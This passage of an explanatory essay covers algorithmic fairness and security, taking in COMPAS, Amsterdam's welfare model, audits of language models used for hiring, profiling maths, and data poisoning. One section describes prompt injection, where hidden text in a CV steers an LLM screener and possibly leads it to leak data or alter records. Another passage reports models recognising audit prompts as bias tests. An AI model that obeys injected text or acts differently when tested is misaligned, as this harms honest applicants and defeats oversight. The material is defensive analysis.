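The identity became well known through a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for either group. Other researchers found that the scores were well calibrated for both groups.

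*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both sides could be right. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. With those base rates, a tool with the same false discovery rate and true positive rate for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

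Northpointe's defenders can argue that a judge needs a rating to mean the same thing for every defendant. ProPublica's side can answer that people who will not reoffend should not face a greater risk of jail because of their race. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates lead to unequal punishment of people who do not reoffend.

She also considers how courts might change the balance. To equalise the false positive rates while keeping ratings equally reliable for both groups, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. Letting reliability differ slightly between the groups allows a much wider range of error rates, and she thinks this may be better in some cases.

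### When the base rates are wrong

All these calculations treat recorded outcomes as true. But a court records a new offence only if the police catch someone. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, that group's recorded base rate will be too high relative to the other's.

Amsterdam's labels could have had a similar fault. Suppose that 47% of applications in both groups deserved an investigation, but that out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, staff also labelled 130 as deserving one when their applications were sound. The recorded base rate for non-Dutch applicants would be 60%, about the same as in the city's data.

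The error would also hide some of the model's mistakes. The first model flagged about 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and the records counted 177 of those flags as wrong. If staff had mislabelled another 100 of the flagged applications that were in fact sound, the true number of wrong flags would be 277. The false discovery rate would be 52% instead of 33%, and the false positive rate 52% instead of 44%. No fairness test on the same records could reveal this. The city would need more reliable labels, for example from several officials who each judged a random sample of applications without seeing the applicant's nationality.

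### Language models that screen job applicants

Audits of language models used in hiring often avoid the problem of base rates by giving the model two applications that are identical except for the name. Any consistent difference in the answers must then come from the name.

The results depend heavily on the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications and asked whether to invite the applicants to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose applicants with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. A field experiment at large US companies found a 1.6-point gap among human recruiters. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most later models also favoured women, while GPT-3.5 favoured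 men.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave better first overcorrected the bias and then brought it closer to zero. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Their explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it and included only one model from before 2024.

An employer might instruct a model to ignore race and gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions. The instructions worked in simple tests, where the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When the researchers kept the instructions but added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Asking some models to reason before deciding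 removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have alerted a recruiter to the bias.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for texts about different groups and found a direction, u, along which the averages differed. They then took the midpoint between the groups, b, and moved every activation v to that point along the direction:

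v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v · u is the activation's position along u. If the two groups averaged 2 and 6, the midpoint would be 4, so an activation at 5.5 would move to 4 and the rest of the activation would not change. The researchers did this for race and gender.

The change kept the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, in the realistic tests. It also worked when the only sign of race in a CV was the name of a college. These results are better evidence of a robust correction than Amsterdam had, because the researchers found the directions in one set of texts and tested the change on different ones. However, the change lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also requires access to a model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

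More recent models may need less correction. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests to five current models about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between white and other applicants showed a significant difference after they allowed for the number of tests. In hiring, the data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one an earlier study had found in another field, but in lending and triage they were not.

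The same study found that the design of an audit can affect its result. When candidates were identical except for their names, the models always ranked them equally, and when asked what the request was for, their answers usually described it as a fairness or bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of candidates with different qualifications, which the models rarely identified as a test. The first candidate on the list gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any difference by race. An employer can reduce this order effect by shuffling the list and averaging several rankings.

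A model can also pass one kind of test and fail another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions, and asked for a suitable salary. On average, every model suggested higher salaries for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%, in both recruiter roles tested. Where the researchers could detect an effect from names and pronouns, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The rest came from descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, so hiding names would not have removed the whole difference.

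*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that assertive language in job adverts lowered the scores that six openly available models gave female candidates, while language about cooperation partly reversed the effect. Most of the effect depended on telling the model the candidate's demographic group directly, which a real application may not do.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits five years of real decisions at a public employment agency, notes that few independent studies have examined systems in use. Treating identical CVs the same also doesn't show that a model chooses good employees, since a model that picked people at random would, on average, treat them the same too.

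### Two readings of Amsterdam

De Zwart thinks Smart Check was a bad idea from the start and that no technical adjustment could have saved it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives this view some support, reporting that the city followed all the advice on responsible AI and still failed. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, now rules out using AI to assess applicants.

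But one failed model is weak evidence that fair welfare scoring is impossible. Smart Check was trained on a few thousand subjective labels, and its threshold was badly suited to ordinary applicants. The fairness identity doesn't settle the question either, because it applies equally to caseworkers, who also make mistakes about groups with different base rates.

The other reading is that the pilot worked as intended. The city had decided in advance to check whether the model was biased and whether it was better than caseworkers. It found flaws that the earlier tests had missed and ended the pilot within months. De Koning wanted about another year to improve the model, but the model had led to more investigations without finding problems more reliably, so it was hard to justify even if its bias was partly due to chance.

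The second reading fits the evidence better, although the pilot did expose real applicants to needless checks. Ending the pilot did not make the old process fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whose mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center story.

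De Zwart's more basic objection is that a city should not treat people as suspects because of patterns in other people's records, and a successful pilot would not have answered it. Hilde Weerts, who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that these methods can measure a difference between groups but can't determine whether there is a good reason for it. She thinks fraud detection algorithms could be acceptable in some cases, but that the money might be better spent on preventing fraud. De Zwart suggests that the city could instead look for people who are entitled to welfare and have not applied. If that kind of model made a mistake, someone might spend a few minutes reading an unnecessary letter, rather than weeks without money while an investigator goes through their bank statements.

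## How does a delegated decision become a security weakness?

Few of Amsterdam's welfare applicants were trying to deceive anyone, but institutions also use scores to find people who work hard to avoid notice, such as smugglers, tax evaders and terrorists. These people can find out whom a rule selects and change their behaviour. Even if they don't, the obvious way of using a risk score to find a rare offender may be no better than using none.

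### Looking for one offender among 10,000

Suppose exactly one of N air travellers is planning an attack, and security staff can identify the attacker only by a thorough search. Traveller i is the attacker with probability pᵢ. For each search, staff pick traveller i with probability qᵢ. They keep no record of past searches, so they may pick the same traveller repeatedly.

If person i is the offender, staff will need 1/qᵢ searches on average to find them, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. Averaging over everyone who might be the offender gives:

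expected number of searches = Σ pᵢ ÷ qᵢ

If staff search everyone equally often, each q is 1/N and the sum is N. If they search people in proportion to their risk, q equals p, so every term is 1 and the sum is again N. William Press, a computational biologist who drew attention to this result, explains in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* that searching in proportion to risk wastes effort on repeated searches of innocent people with high scores.

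The best rule lies between the two. Raising qᵢ slightly lowers the expected number of searches at a rate of pᵢ ÷ qᵢ². At the best allocation this rate must be the same for everyone, because otherwise staff could improve matters by moving searches from one person to another. *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?* (2012) uses this condition to derive the answer:

qᵢ = √pᵢ ÷ Σ√pⱼ

The expected number of searches is then (Σ√pⱼ)².

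If 100 of 10,000 travellers are each 100 times as likely as any of the others to be the offender, the chance that the offender is one of those 100 is about 50%. The first three rows of the table apply to staff who keep no record of whom they have searched, and the last two apply to staff who keep one.

| Rule | Average searches if the offender is one of the 100 | Average searches if the offender is one of the 9,900 | Overall average |
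|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally often | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 199 | 19,900 | 10,000 |
| By the square root of risk | 1,090 | 10,900 | 5,970 |
| Random order, no repeats | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Likeliest first, no repeats | 50 | 5,050 | 2,538 |

Under the square-root rule, staff search a high-risk traveller ten times as often as anyone else, rather than 100 times. The rule needs about 40% fewer searches than either of the first two.

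The last two rows follow from *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013), which compares 16 versions of the problem. If staff can remember whom they have searched and choose the order, they should start with the likeliest person and work down. In this example, a list of past searches helps more than accurate risk scores, because searching in random order without repeats takes 5,000 searches, while the best rule without a list takes 5,970.

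Hoogstrate and Klaassen also show that frequent flyers should face a lower chance of a search on each trip, because they pass the checkpoint more often. If a search can miss the offender, staff who keep no records should use the square root of p ÷ s, where s is the chance that a search of the offender succeeds, which means searching more often where searches are less likely to succeed.

Under the square-root rule, staff would search someone ten times as likely to be a terrorist only about three times as often. Press doubts that the remaining benefit justifies profiling at all. All these rules also need accurate probabilities, which Scientific American's *Face Value* says are hard to obtain.

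### When there is only one chance

Press measures how long it takes to find the offender, which assumes that staff will get another chance if they miss the first time. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects that a bomber who gets past the checkpoint does not come back. Airport staff should therefore minimise the chance that the bomber boards the plane, which they do best by searching the people most likely to be bombers, as many as capacity allows.

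Meng's example has 880 passengers, one of whom is a terrorist, and enough staff to search 220. Forty passengers each have a 1% chance of being the terrorist, 200 each have a 0.25% chance, and 640 each have a chance of about 0.016%. The terrorist escapes 75% of the time if staff search 220 people at random, 34% under the square-root rule, and 15% if they search the 220 most likely suspects. Meng also corrects an error in a later article by Press, whose formula for selecting several people at once could give probabilities above 1.

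Random searching does better than the square-root rule when the offender has to pass many times. In Meng's example, an offender facing 20 rounds of searches escapes all of them about 0.3% of the time under random searching and about 0.7% of the time under the square-root rule. The square-root rule does worse because it gives each low-risk passenger only a one-in-eight chance of being searched in each round, compared with one in four under random searching. Random searching also requires no estimates of anyone's risk.

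The invented benefits office resembles Meng's airport more than Press's because it keeps records of its inspections and has one good opportunity to stop a wrong payment before the money goes out. If applicants never changed their behaviour, the office would be right to inspect the highest scores. Targeting can also spare innocent people. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* reports that if police frisked only people likely to be carrying a weapon, they would find almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks.

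### What the unwatched group does

An agency with a fixed number of staff can check one group more only by checking others less. Harcourt (2011), in *Minority Report*, argues that this can increase total crime. If the other groups respond strongly to being watched less, they may add more crimes than the targeted group stops committing. In *Harcourt contra divinationem*, a review of Harcourt's book on the subject, Shalizi points out that police exist to reduce crime, which is a different goal from achieving a high success rate for searches.

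Here is an invented town of 100,000 people where police can make 10,000 checks a year. Each check on an offender uncovers the offence.

| | Equal checks | Targeted checks |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the targeted group (20,000 people) | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Checks on everyone else (80,000 people) | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Offences by the targeted group | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| Offences by everyone else | 3,200 | 3,600 |
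| All offences | 4,800 | 5,000 |
| Offences found | 480 | 600 |

Offences rise by 200, but the police would probably call the policy a success because they find 25% more offences than before. They moved 4,000 checks from everyone else to the targeted group. Each extra check on the targeted group deters 0.05 offences, but each check withdrawn from everyone else adds 0.1, so each move adds 0.05 offences.

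The result of this calculation depends on how many offences one more check deters in each group. Shalizi thinks that the relative size of the groups also matters, since a majority contains more people who might start offending. But withdrawing a given number of checks from a larger group also changes each member's risk by less, so the two effects of size cancel out.

Harcourt guesses that groups with high offending rates respond less to policing, because whatever pushes their members towards crime also makes them harder to deter. Even if he is right, the difference may be too small for targeting to raise total crime. Economists measure responsiveness as an elasticity, here the percentage fall in offending when checks rise by 1%. In the example, the targeted group starts with twice the offending rate of everyone else, so the same percentage fall prevents twice as many offences per person.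 A small shift towards targeting would therefore increase crime only if everyone else's elasticity were more than twice the targeted group's.

Harcourt admits that nobody knows the real numbers. *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective (2008)* replies that profiling is always efficient if properly implemented. That could be right for an agency that knew how each group responds, since it could move checks between the groups until one more would deter equally many offences in either. An agency that knows only the offending rates can't find that point. Moskos, who also reviewed Harcourt's book, finds its argument intriguing but more convincing in theory than in practice.

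Some evidence suggests that terrorists switch methods. Harcourt (2006), in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, cites research finding that after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell dramatically, but bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking rose by proportionally more. Metal detectors screen everyone, so this is not direct evidence about profiling, but it suggests that an agency should count all attacks, not only the kind it is trying to stop. Harcourt adds that because attacks are rare, a group has a long time between attempts to recruit someone who doesn't fit the profile.

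### Learning the rule by trial

Harcourt's mechanism requires only that offenders be somewhat sensitive to the risk of being caught, but an organised group can also test the system and plan around it. In 2002 Chakrabarti and Strauss argued that terrorists could defeat the system that US airports used to select passengers for extra screening. Members of a group would take ordinary flights, carrying nothing illegal, and note who got extra screening. The group would then assign the attack to a member the system had treated as low-risk. That person would face extra screening only if staff picked them at random.

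Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, built a model to test how much this matters. Let C be the chance that the system rates a terrorist as high-risk, and r the share of low-risk passengers whom staff select at random for extra screening. Basic screening stops an attacker with probability d₁ and extra screening with probability d₂. The attack then succeeds with probability:

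(1 − C)(1 − r)(1 − d₁) + (C + (1 − C)r)(1 − d₂)

The model also includes deterrence. A group gives up if its chance of success is below some threshold T.

In the example, C is 60%, d₁ is 20%, d₂ is 85%, T is 25%, and there are no random selections. Without a trial flight, a lone terrorist has a 41% chance of success, which is above the threshold, so they attack. With a trial flight, the terrorist has a 60% chance of learning that the system rates them as high-risk. Their chance of success would then be 15%, which is below the threshold, so they give up. Otherwise they attack with an 80% chance of success. The overall chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.4 × 80%, or 32%, which is lower than it would be without the trial flight.

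This reassuring result depends on the terrorist being alone. With the same numbers, a group of two has a 64% chance of including at least one low-risk member, which raises the overall chance of success to 51%. For a group of three, the overall chance is 63%. These figures assume that the system rates each member independently. Martonosi and Barnett think this may overstate the danger, since intelligence services might notice connections between members. A rule that attackers can learn is therefore a serious weakness when a group can test it with several people, but less so when the attacker is one person who is easily discouraged.

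The model also suggests where to spend money. When random selections are rare, the chance of stopping an attempted attack is roughly:

d₁ + C × (d₂ − d₁)

With the values Martonosi and Barnett consider plausible (C = 50%, d₁ = 20%, d₂ = 50%), this comes to 35%. To raise it to 40%, an airport could improve the screening everyone undergoes by five percentage points. To get the same gain from better profiling, it would have to raise C to about 67%. Deterrence can add to the benefit. If T is equally likely to be anywhere between 25% and 75%, raising the figure to 40% lowers the chance of a successful attack from 52% to 42%.

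Martonosi and Barnett say that nobody knows the true values and call their own mildly educated guesses. They note that the system flagged only six of the 19 hijackers on 11 September 2001. The general lesson for a benefits office still seems sound. A basic check on every application, such as comparing stated wages with payroll records, protects against people who have learned how to get a low score.

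### Changing the facts that a score uses

Ordinary people, not only criminals, can adapt to a score. Researchers call it strategic classification when people change the facts recorded about them to get a better decision. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of bank customers who alter their payment patterns because a credit model uses those patterns. In another example, a family buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success.

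When people change their behaviour to improve a score, the outcome it predicts may improve too. For example, a customer who starts paying bills on time and keeps doing so may really become less of a risk to the bank. But if a family buys books that nobody reads, only the score improves. This second kind of change is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, and it weakens the relationship that the model learned from older records.

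Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. The loan is worth £400 to an applicant, who can pay £50 to raise their score by one point without becoming more likely to repay. Anyone with a true score of 52 or more can gain by paying to reach 60. If the bank expects this, it can raise its cut-off to 68, which only people with true scores of 60 or more will find worth reaching.

The bank's decisions are now as accurate as before, but its good customers bear the cost. A borrower with a true score of 62 must spend £300 to look like a 68, and gets no loan otherwise. If the cost of manipulation varies, the rule also favours people who can improve their paperwork cheaply. An applicant who has an accountant and pays £25 a point can reach 68 from a true score of 52, while one who pays £100 a point needs a true score of at least 64.

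Wang and colleagues describe a more disturbing incentive in medicine. LYFT (Life Years from Transplant) was a proposed score for allocating donated kidneys according to how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get one, so people with kidney disease would have had a reason not to look after their remaining kidney function. Presumably few patients would harm themselves to move up a queue, and Wang and colleagues present the case as a flawed incentive without claiming that anyone acted on it. But a designer who looked only at the accuracy of the predicted survival times would not notice the problem.

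### Small changes to many inputs

An attacker who can alter the data entering a model may be able to change its output without making any single change large enough to notice. Take a simple score that multiplies each of 200 inputs by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Changing one input by 0.1 moves the score by only 0.001. Changing all 200 by 0.1, each in the direction that lowers the score, moves it by:

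200 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.2

That would take an application from 0.5 to 0.3, below the benefits office's threshold of 0.4. Models that read images are more complicated but can have the same weakness. An image contains many thousands of numbers, and a tiny change to each may be invisible to a doctor or a clerk. A short form with 15 verified answers leaves much less room for such changes, though one false answer may matter more.

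Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that such attacks have a benign counterpart, algorithmic recourse, which means telling a refused applicant how to get a different decision. Both involve finding the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the outcome. An explanation that helps an honest applicant can therefore also help a dishonest one, unless the facts in it are hard to fake.

### Corrupting the records

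An attacker can also tamper with the records used to train a model, which security researchers call data poisoning. The attack can target a particular group and still leave the overall figures looking normal.

Suppose the benefits office has records of 10,000 past inspections, 500 of which concern a minority group. Inspectors cut or refused 20% of awards, both in that group and among everyone else. Somebody then adds 125 false records showing that inspectors cut group members' awards.

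| | Records | Award cut or refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group, before | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Minority group, after | 625 | 225 | 36% |
| All records, before | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| All records, after | 10,125 | 2,125 | 21% |

A model that can identify the group's members, even indirectly, will now overstate their risk and send more of them for inspection. Only about 1% of the records are false, and the overall rate has risen by one percentage point. Testing the model on held-back records or correcting it for bias would not reliably help, because both would rely on the same false entries.

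An attacker may not need access to a computer to influence an algorithm's predictions. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts repeated referrals, so a neighbour with a grudge can add to the county's record of that outcome by repeatedly reporting a family. If enough people made malicious reports about one kind of family, a model retrained on those records would predict more referrals for similar families. Sincere but prejudiced callers would produce the same records, so the office would need to check the reports themselves to tell malice from prejudice.

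### Instructions hidden in documents

An institution that uses a language model to assess documents also risks the model following instructions written in those documents. In an ordinary scoring model, an applicant's answers are numbers that go into a fixed formula, so a false answer can change the score but not the formula. A language model receives both the employer's instructions and the applicant's CV as text, and processes them in the same way. Developers can mark where the CV begins and train the model to treat what follows only as information, but nothing in the basic design guarantees that it will.

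A CV can contain a sentence that the model screening it treats as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. The sentence may be hard for a person to see, so a recruiter reading the CV may not know why the model rated it so highly. If the model compares several candidates, text in one CV could also affect how it rates the others. Even when it doesn't, honest applicants lose out, because an employer with ten interview places who gives one to the applicant who added the instruction has only nine left for everyone else.

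The possible damage depends on what the institution lets the model do. If the model can only return a score, an attacker can at worst obtain a wrong score. If it can also open other files, send messages or update records, a hidden instruction might lead it to disclose another applicant's details or alter a decision unrelated to the document. Giving a model fewer powers limits the harm even if nobody can prevent every injection.

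To judge this risk, an employer has to test the whole system on CVs that contain attacks, including the software that converts documents into text, and repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model. Accuracy on ordinary CVs, which contain no attacks, doesn't measure the risk.

### When many institutions use one model

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can usually try another, but this offers less protection if the employers use the same model. Suppose that 100,000 qualified people apply to the same ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the employers' errors are independent, almost certainly no one will be rejected by all ten, but if a shared model makes the same decision about each applicant at every employer, 10,000 people will be.

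| Source of the errors | Share wrongly rejected by each employer | People wrongly rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent processes | 10% | almost certainly none |
| Half from a shared model, half independent | 10% | about 5,000 |
| One shared model | 10% | 10,000 |

No employer can see the difference in its own figures, because its error rate is 10% in every row. To measure the problem, a researcher has to follow the same people across employers and compare the number rejected everywhere with the number expected if the decisions were independent. The researcher also needs to know who was qualified, since some people are rejected everywhere because they can't do the job, and independent recruiters would reject them too.

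Sharing a model has the same effect on security. Someone who learns how to get a false invoice or CV past one institution's model can use that method at every other institution that shares the model. In the airport example, a trial flight from one airport would reveal how all the others rate the same passenger.

Shared models have some advantages. A supplier can correct an error for every customer at once, and outside researchers may find it easier to examine one widely used product than hundreds of local ones. Epic's sepsis tool, with hundreds of hospital customers, illustrates both the benefits and the drawbacks of sharing a model. Wang and colleagues report that Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all version after the outside study of the tool's accuracy and a series of news stories.

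Using different suppliers reduces the risk only if their models make different mistakes. Two suppliers may have trained on the same records, or built their products on the same language model. A buyer can check by running both products on the same past cases and counting the cases that both get wrong. If each is wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 1%. If both are wrong in nearly 10%, the second product offers hardly any protection.

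### What random checks buy, and what they cost

The simplest defence against people who have learned a rule is to make part of the selection random. The benefits office inspects the 200 applications that score above 0.4, so anyone who can stay below that score avoids inspection. It could instead raise the threshold until the model flags only 160, and use the other 40 inspections on applications drawn at random from the remaining 840.

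The 40 applications no longer flagged were the least risky of the 200. If about 40% of them were wrong, the office misses 16 wrong applications it used to catch. The random inspections find about five wrong applications. If nobody changes their behaviour, the office therefore catches 109 a month instead of 120 and needlessly inspects 91 people instead of 80.

In return, every application below the threshold now has a one in 21 chance of inspection. This would not deter a calculating fraudster who applies once, unless the penalty were more than 20 times the gain. Someone who sent in 12 false applications would have a 44% chance of at least one inspection, so random checks work better against repeated fraud than against a single attempt. In Martonosi and Barnett's example, randomly searching 20% of low-risk passengers would cut an attacker's chance of success from 80% to 67%, if the attacker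 knew they were rated low-risk. Reducing that chance below the 25% deterrence threshold would require searching about 85% of low-risk passengers.

The stronger argument for random checks may be that the office learns from them. After a year, it can use 480 inspections of people the model did not flag to estimate the share of wrong applications in that group to within about three percentage points. If that share rises, people may have learned to evade the model. Random inspections also supply outcomes missing from selective records and can expose poisoned data. In the earlier example, a random sample of 200 people from the minority group would normally be enough to show that the true rate is near 20%, not 36%.

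### Protecting the inputs and the records

An office can also rely on facts that applicants can't easily change, for instance by taking wages from an employer's payroll return instead of the applicant's form. This makes lying harder, but applicants then bear the consequences of payroll errors, and the office has to collect more information about everyone. Dropping easily manipulated questions avoids both drawbacks but may make the model less accurate. The loss of accuracy could be smaller than an estimate based on old records, because the answers would become less informative once people learned that they affected the decision.

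An employer can split document screening into stages. A language model first copies specified facts, such as qualifications and dates, into fixed fields, and separate software then checks and compares them. A hidden instruction in a CV would have less influence than if the same model read the CV and chose the successful candidate. The first stage can still go wrong, and a candidate whose experience doesn't fit the fields will be at a disadvantage.

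To protect its training data, the office needs a record of where each entry came from, who changed it and when. It could then trace 125 suspicious entries to one account or batch and retrain without them. The office should also keep a separate set of randomly chosen cases with carefully verified outcomes, and let only a few people edit that set. The main expense is staff time, which recurs each time the office retrains. An office that buys a finished model may be unable to do any of this, in which case it has to rely on the supplier's records.

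### Secrecy and the right to an explanation

Many institutions respond to manipulation by keeping their models secret, as DWP does with its advances model. Secrecy can slow an attacker and may stop someone who gets only one try. It is weaker against organised groups, since the terrorists in Martonosi and Barnett's model learn what they need from trial flights without seeing the system's code.

Secrecy also makes it harder for people to correct mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud and left some with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions were based on incorrect data, but the parents had no way to challenge them. Wang and colleagues argue that a proper process for contesting decisions is expensive enough to undercut the savings that attract institutions to these systems.

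An institution can often explain a decision without publishing its whole model. It could show an applicant the data it holds about them and name the facts that led to an inspection, while withholding the exact weights and threshold. For example, telling applicants that their stated wages don't match their employer's return helps an honest person find an error but gives a dishonest one little help, because the employer's return is hard to change. An explanation based on something trivial, such as the wording of an answer, would be easy to exploit, but the institution should probably not be using such a fact at all.

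Random selection largely avoids the conflict between openness and security, because an office can publish its full method without revealing who will be picked. The public still needs some assurance that the draw is honest. *CITP's Accountable Algorithms*, a post from a technology policy centre at Princeton, argues that many algorithms of public interest can provide this, although sometimes with a loss of efficiency. One reader asked about a harder case, a selection system with a secret list of people it must always choose. A traveller on that list who is searched on every flight will soon work out that the selection isn't random, whatever the airport has published about its method.

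## How does unintended harm differ from deliberate misuse?

Unintended harm occurs when people use a system for its stated purpose and it causes harm they did not seek. The hospital that ranked patients by their medical costs, for example, was trying to help ill people. Misuse occurs when someone uses a system to cause harm, or knowingly accepts harm as the means to an end, as when a fraudster learns to stay below an inspection threshold to get money they have no right to. The distinction matters mainly because measures that stop one often do nothing about the other.

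### A clear case of misuse

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two propaganda campaigns (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT to write forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, using ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft pitches to editors.

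The operators' aims are unusually well documented because they also used the chatbot for office work. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts seem to have used it mostly to write reports for their superiors. In their internal reports, operatives claimed credit for getting false stories into news outlets.

Banning the accounts was a sensible but limited response. OpenAI said the campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The operators can presumably carry on more slowly, or with another company's model.

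### Five points of comparison

| | Unintended harm | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator wanted | The stated purpose, such as getting care to ill patients | The harm, or something that depends on it |
| Whether the system worked as specified | Often yes, because the fault lies in the specification | Often yes, because a working system is more useful to the person misusing it |
| How people notice the harm | They compare outcomes across many people | They trace accounts, messages or payments to someone |
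| Which remedy works | A better target, better data, a different threshold, or dropping the system | Removing access, punishing the person, or making the system harder to abuse |
| Who answers for it | Mainly the institution that chose the system and kept using it | Mainly the person who misused it, and perhaps a supplier that ignored obvious risks |

Unintended harm and deliberate misuse are hard to tell apart by whether the system worked, because it can work in both cases. The hospital's algorithm predicted costs well, and ChatGPT wrote fluent text on request, although its safeguards failed to stop the propagandists.

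The more useful differences are in detection and remedy. A patient who is passed over because of a cost score has no reason to suspect anything, and an investigator who searched the hospital's logs for a culprit would find staff doing their jobs. If the hospital replaced them all with equally well-meaning people, the same patients would still miss out. Better training data might help those patients, but it would not stop a propagandist from misusing an algorithm.

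### Would the harm remain if everyone meant well?

A simple test is whether the harm would remain if everyone involved had good intentions. It would in the invented benefits office, where 80 honest applicants a month would still wait for their money, but the propaganda campaigns would not have happened. The test has to cover everyone involved because the Russian operation's local researchers apparently believed in their work and did not know who was behind it.

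Some harm has both causes. If H is the total harm and H₀ is what would remain if everyone meant well, the share due to bad intentions is:

(H − H₀) ÷ H

Suppose an inspector dislikes 20 honest applicants and adds them to the 80 whom the model wrongly flags. Bad intentions then account for 20 of the 100 needless inspections, and dismissing the inspector would still leave the 80 caused by the model's errors.

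Well-meaning people can be careless, so the test doesn't measure blame. The Model Penal Code, a template for US state criminal laws, makes finer distinctions. It separates harm that people cause purposely, knowingly, recklessly (by ignoring a serious risk they know about) and negligently (by missing a risk they should have noticed). An institution can be reckless or negligent without misusing anything.

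### Where the standard classifications disagree

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, start from the common division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. In an accident, a system behaves in unintended ways. They argue that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, so they add a structural perspective to consider the incentives and competition around a technology. In many situations, they say, changing one person's behaviour would not change the risk much.

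In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars was involved in a fatal crash. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its rivals. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Nobody intended the death, but most of its cause lay in these decisions and pressures rather than in a technical fault.

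*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is a review of general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, that draws on more than 100 experts. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, summarises its three categories of risk as malicious use, in which someone intentionally causes harm; malfunctions, in which a system fails or operates outside its intended parameters; and systemic risks, which are broader harms to society from widespread use.

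*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications and codes most of them by intent. In the March 2026 version, 35% are intentional, 35% are unintentional, and the rest have no specified intent. These shares reflect what people write about and can't show which kind of harm is more common or serious. Usually one person coded each risk, based on how its source presented it, and the researchers have not tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way.

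Under their definition, a risk is intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if the harm is unexpected. A foreseen but unwanted side effect could therefore count as intentional.

The table applies each set of definitions to four cases. Where each case belongs is a matter of judgement. The two hospital cases involve a kind of system that the International AI Safety Report doesn't cover, so classifying them means extending the report's categories.

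| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Bengio and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda campaigns | Misuse | Malicious use | Intentional |
| Medical-cost algorithm before anyone found the bias | Accident, at a stretch | No clear place | Unintentional |
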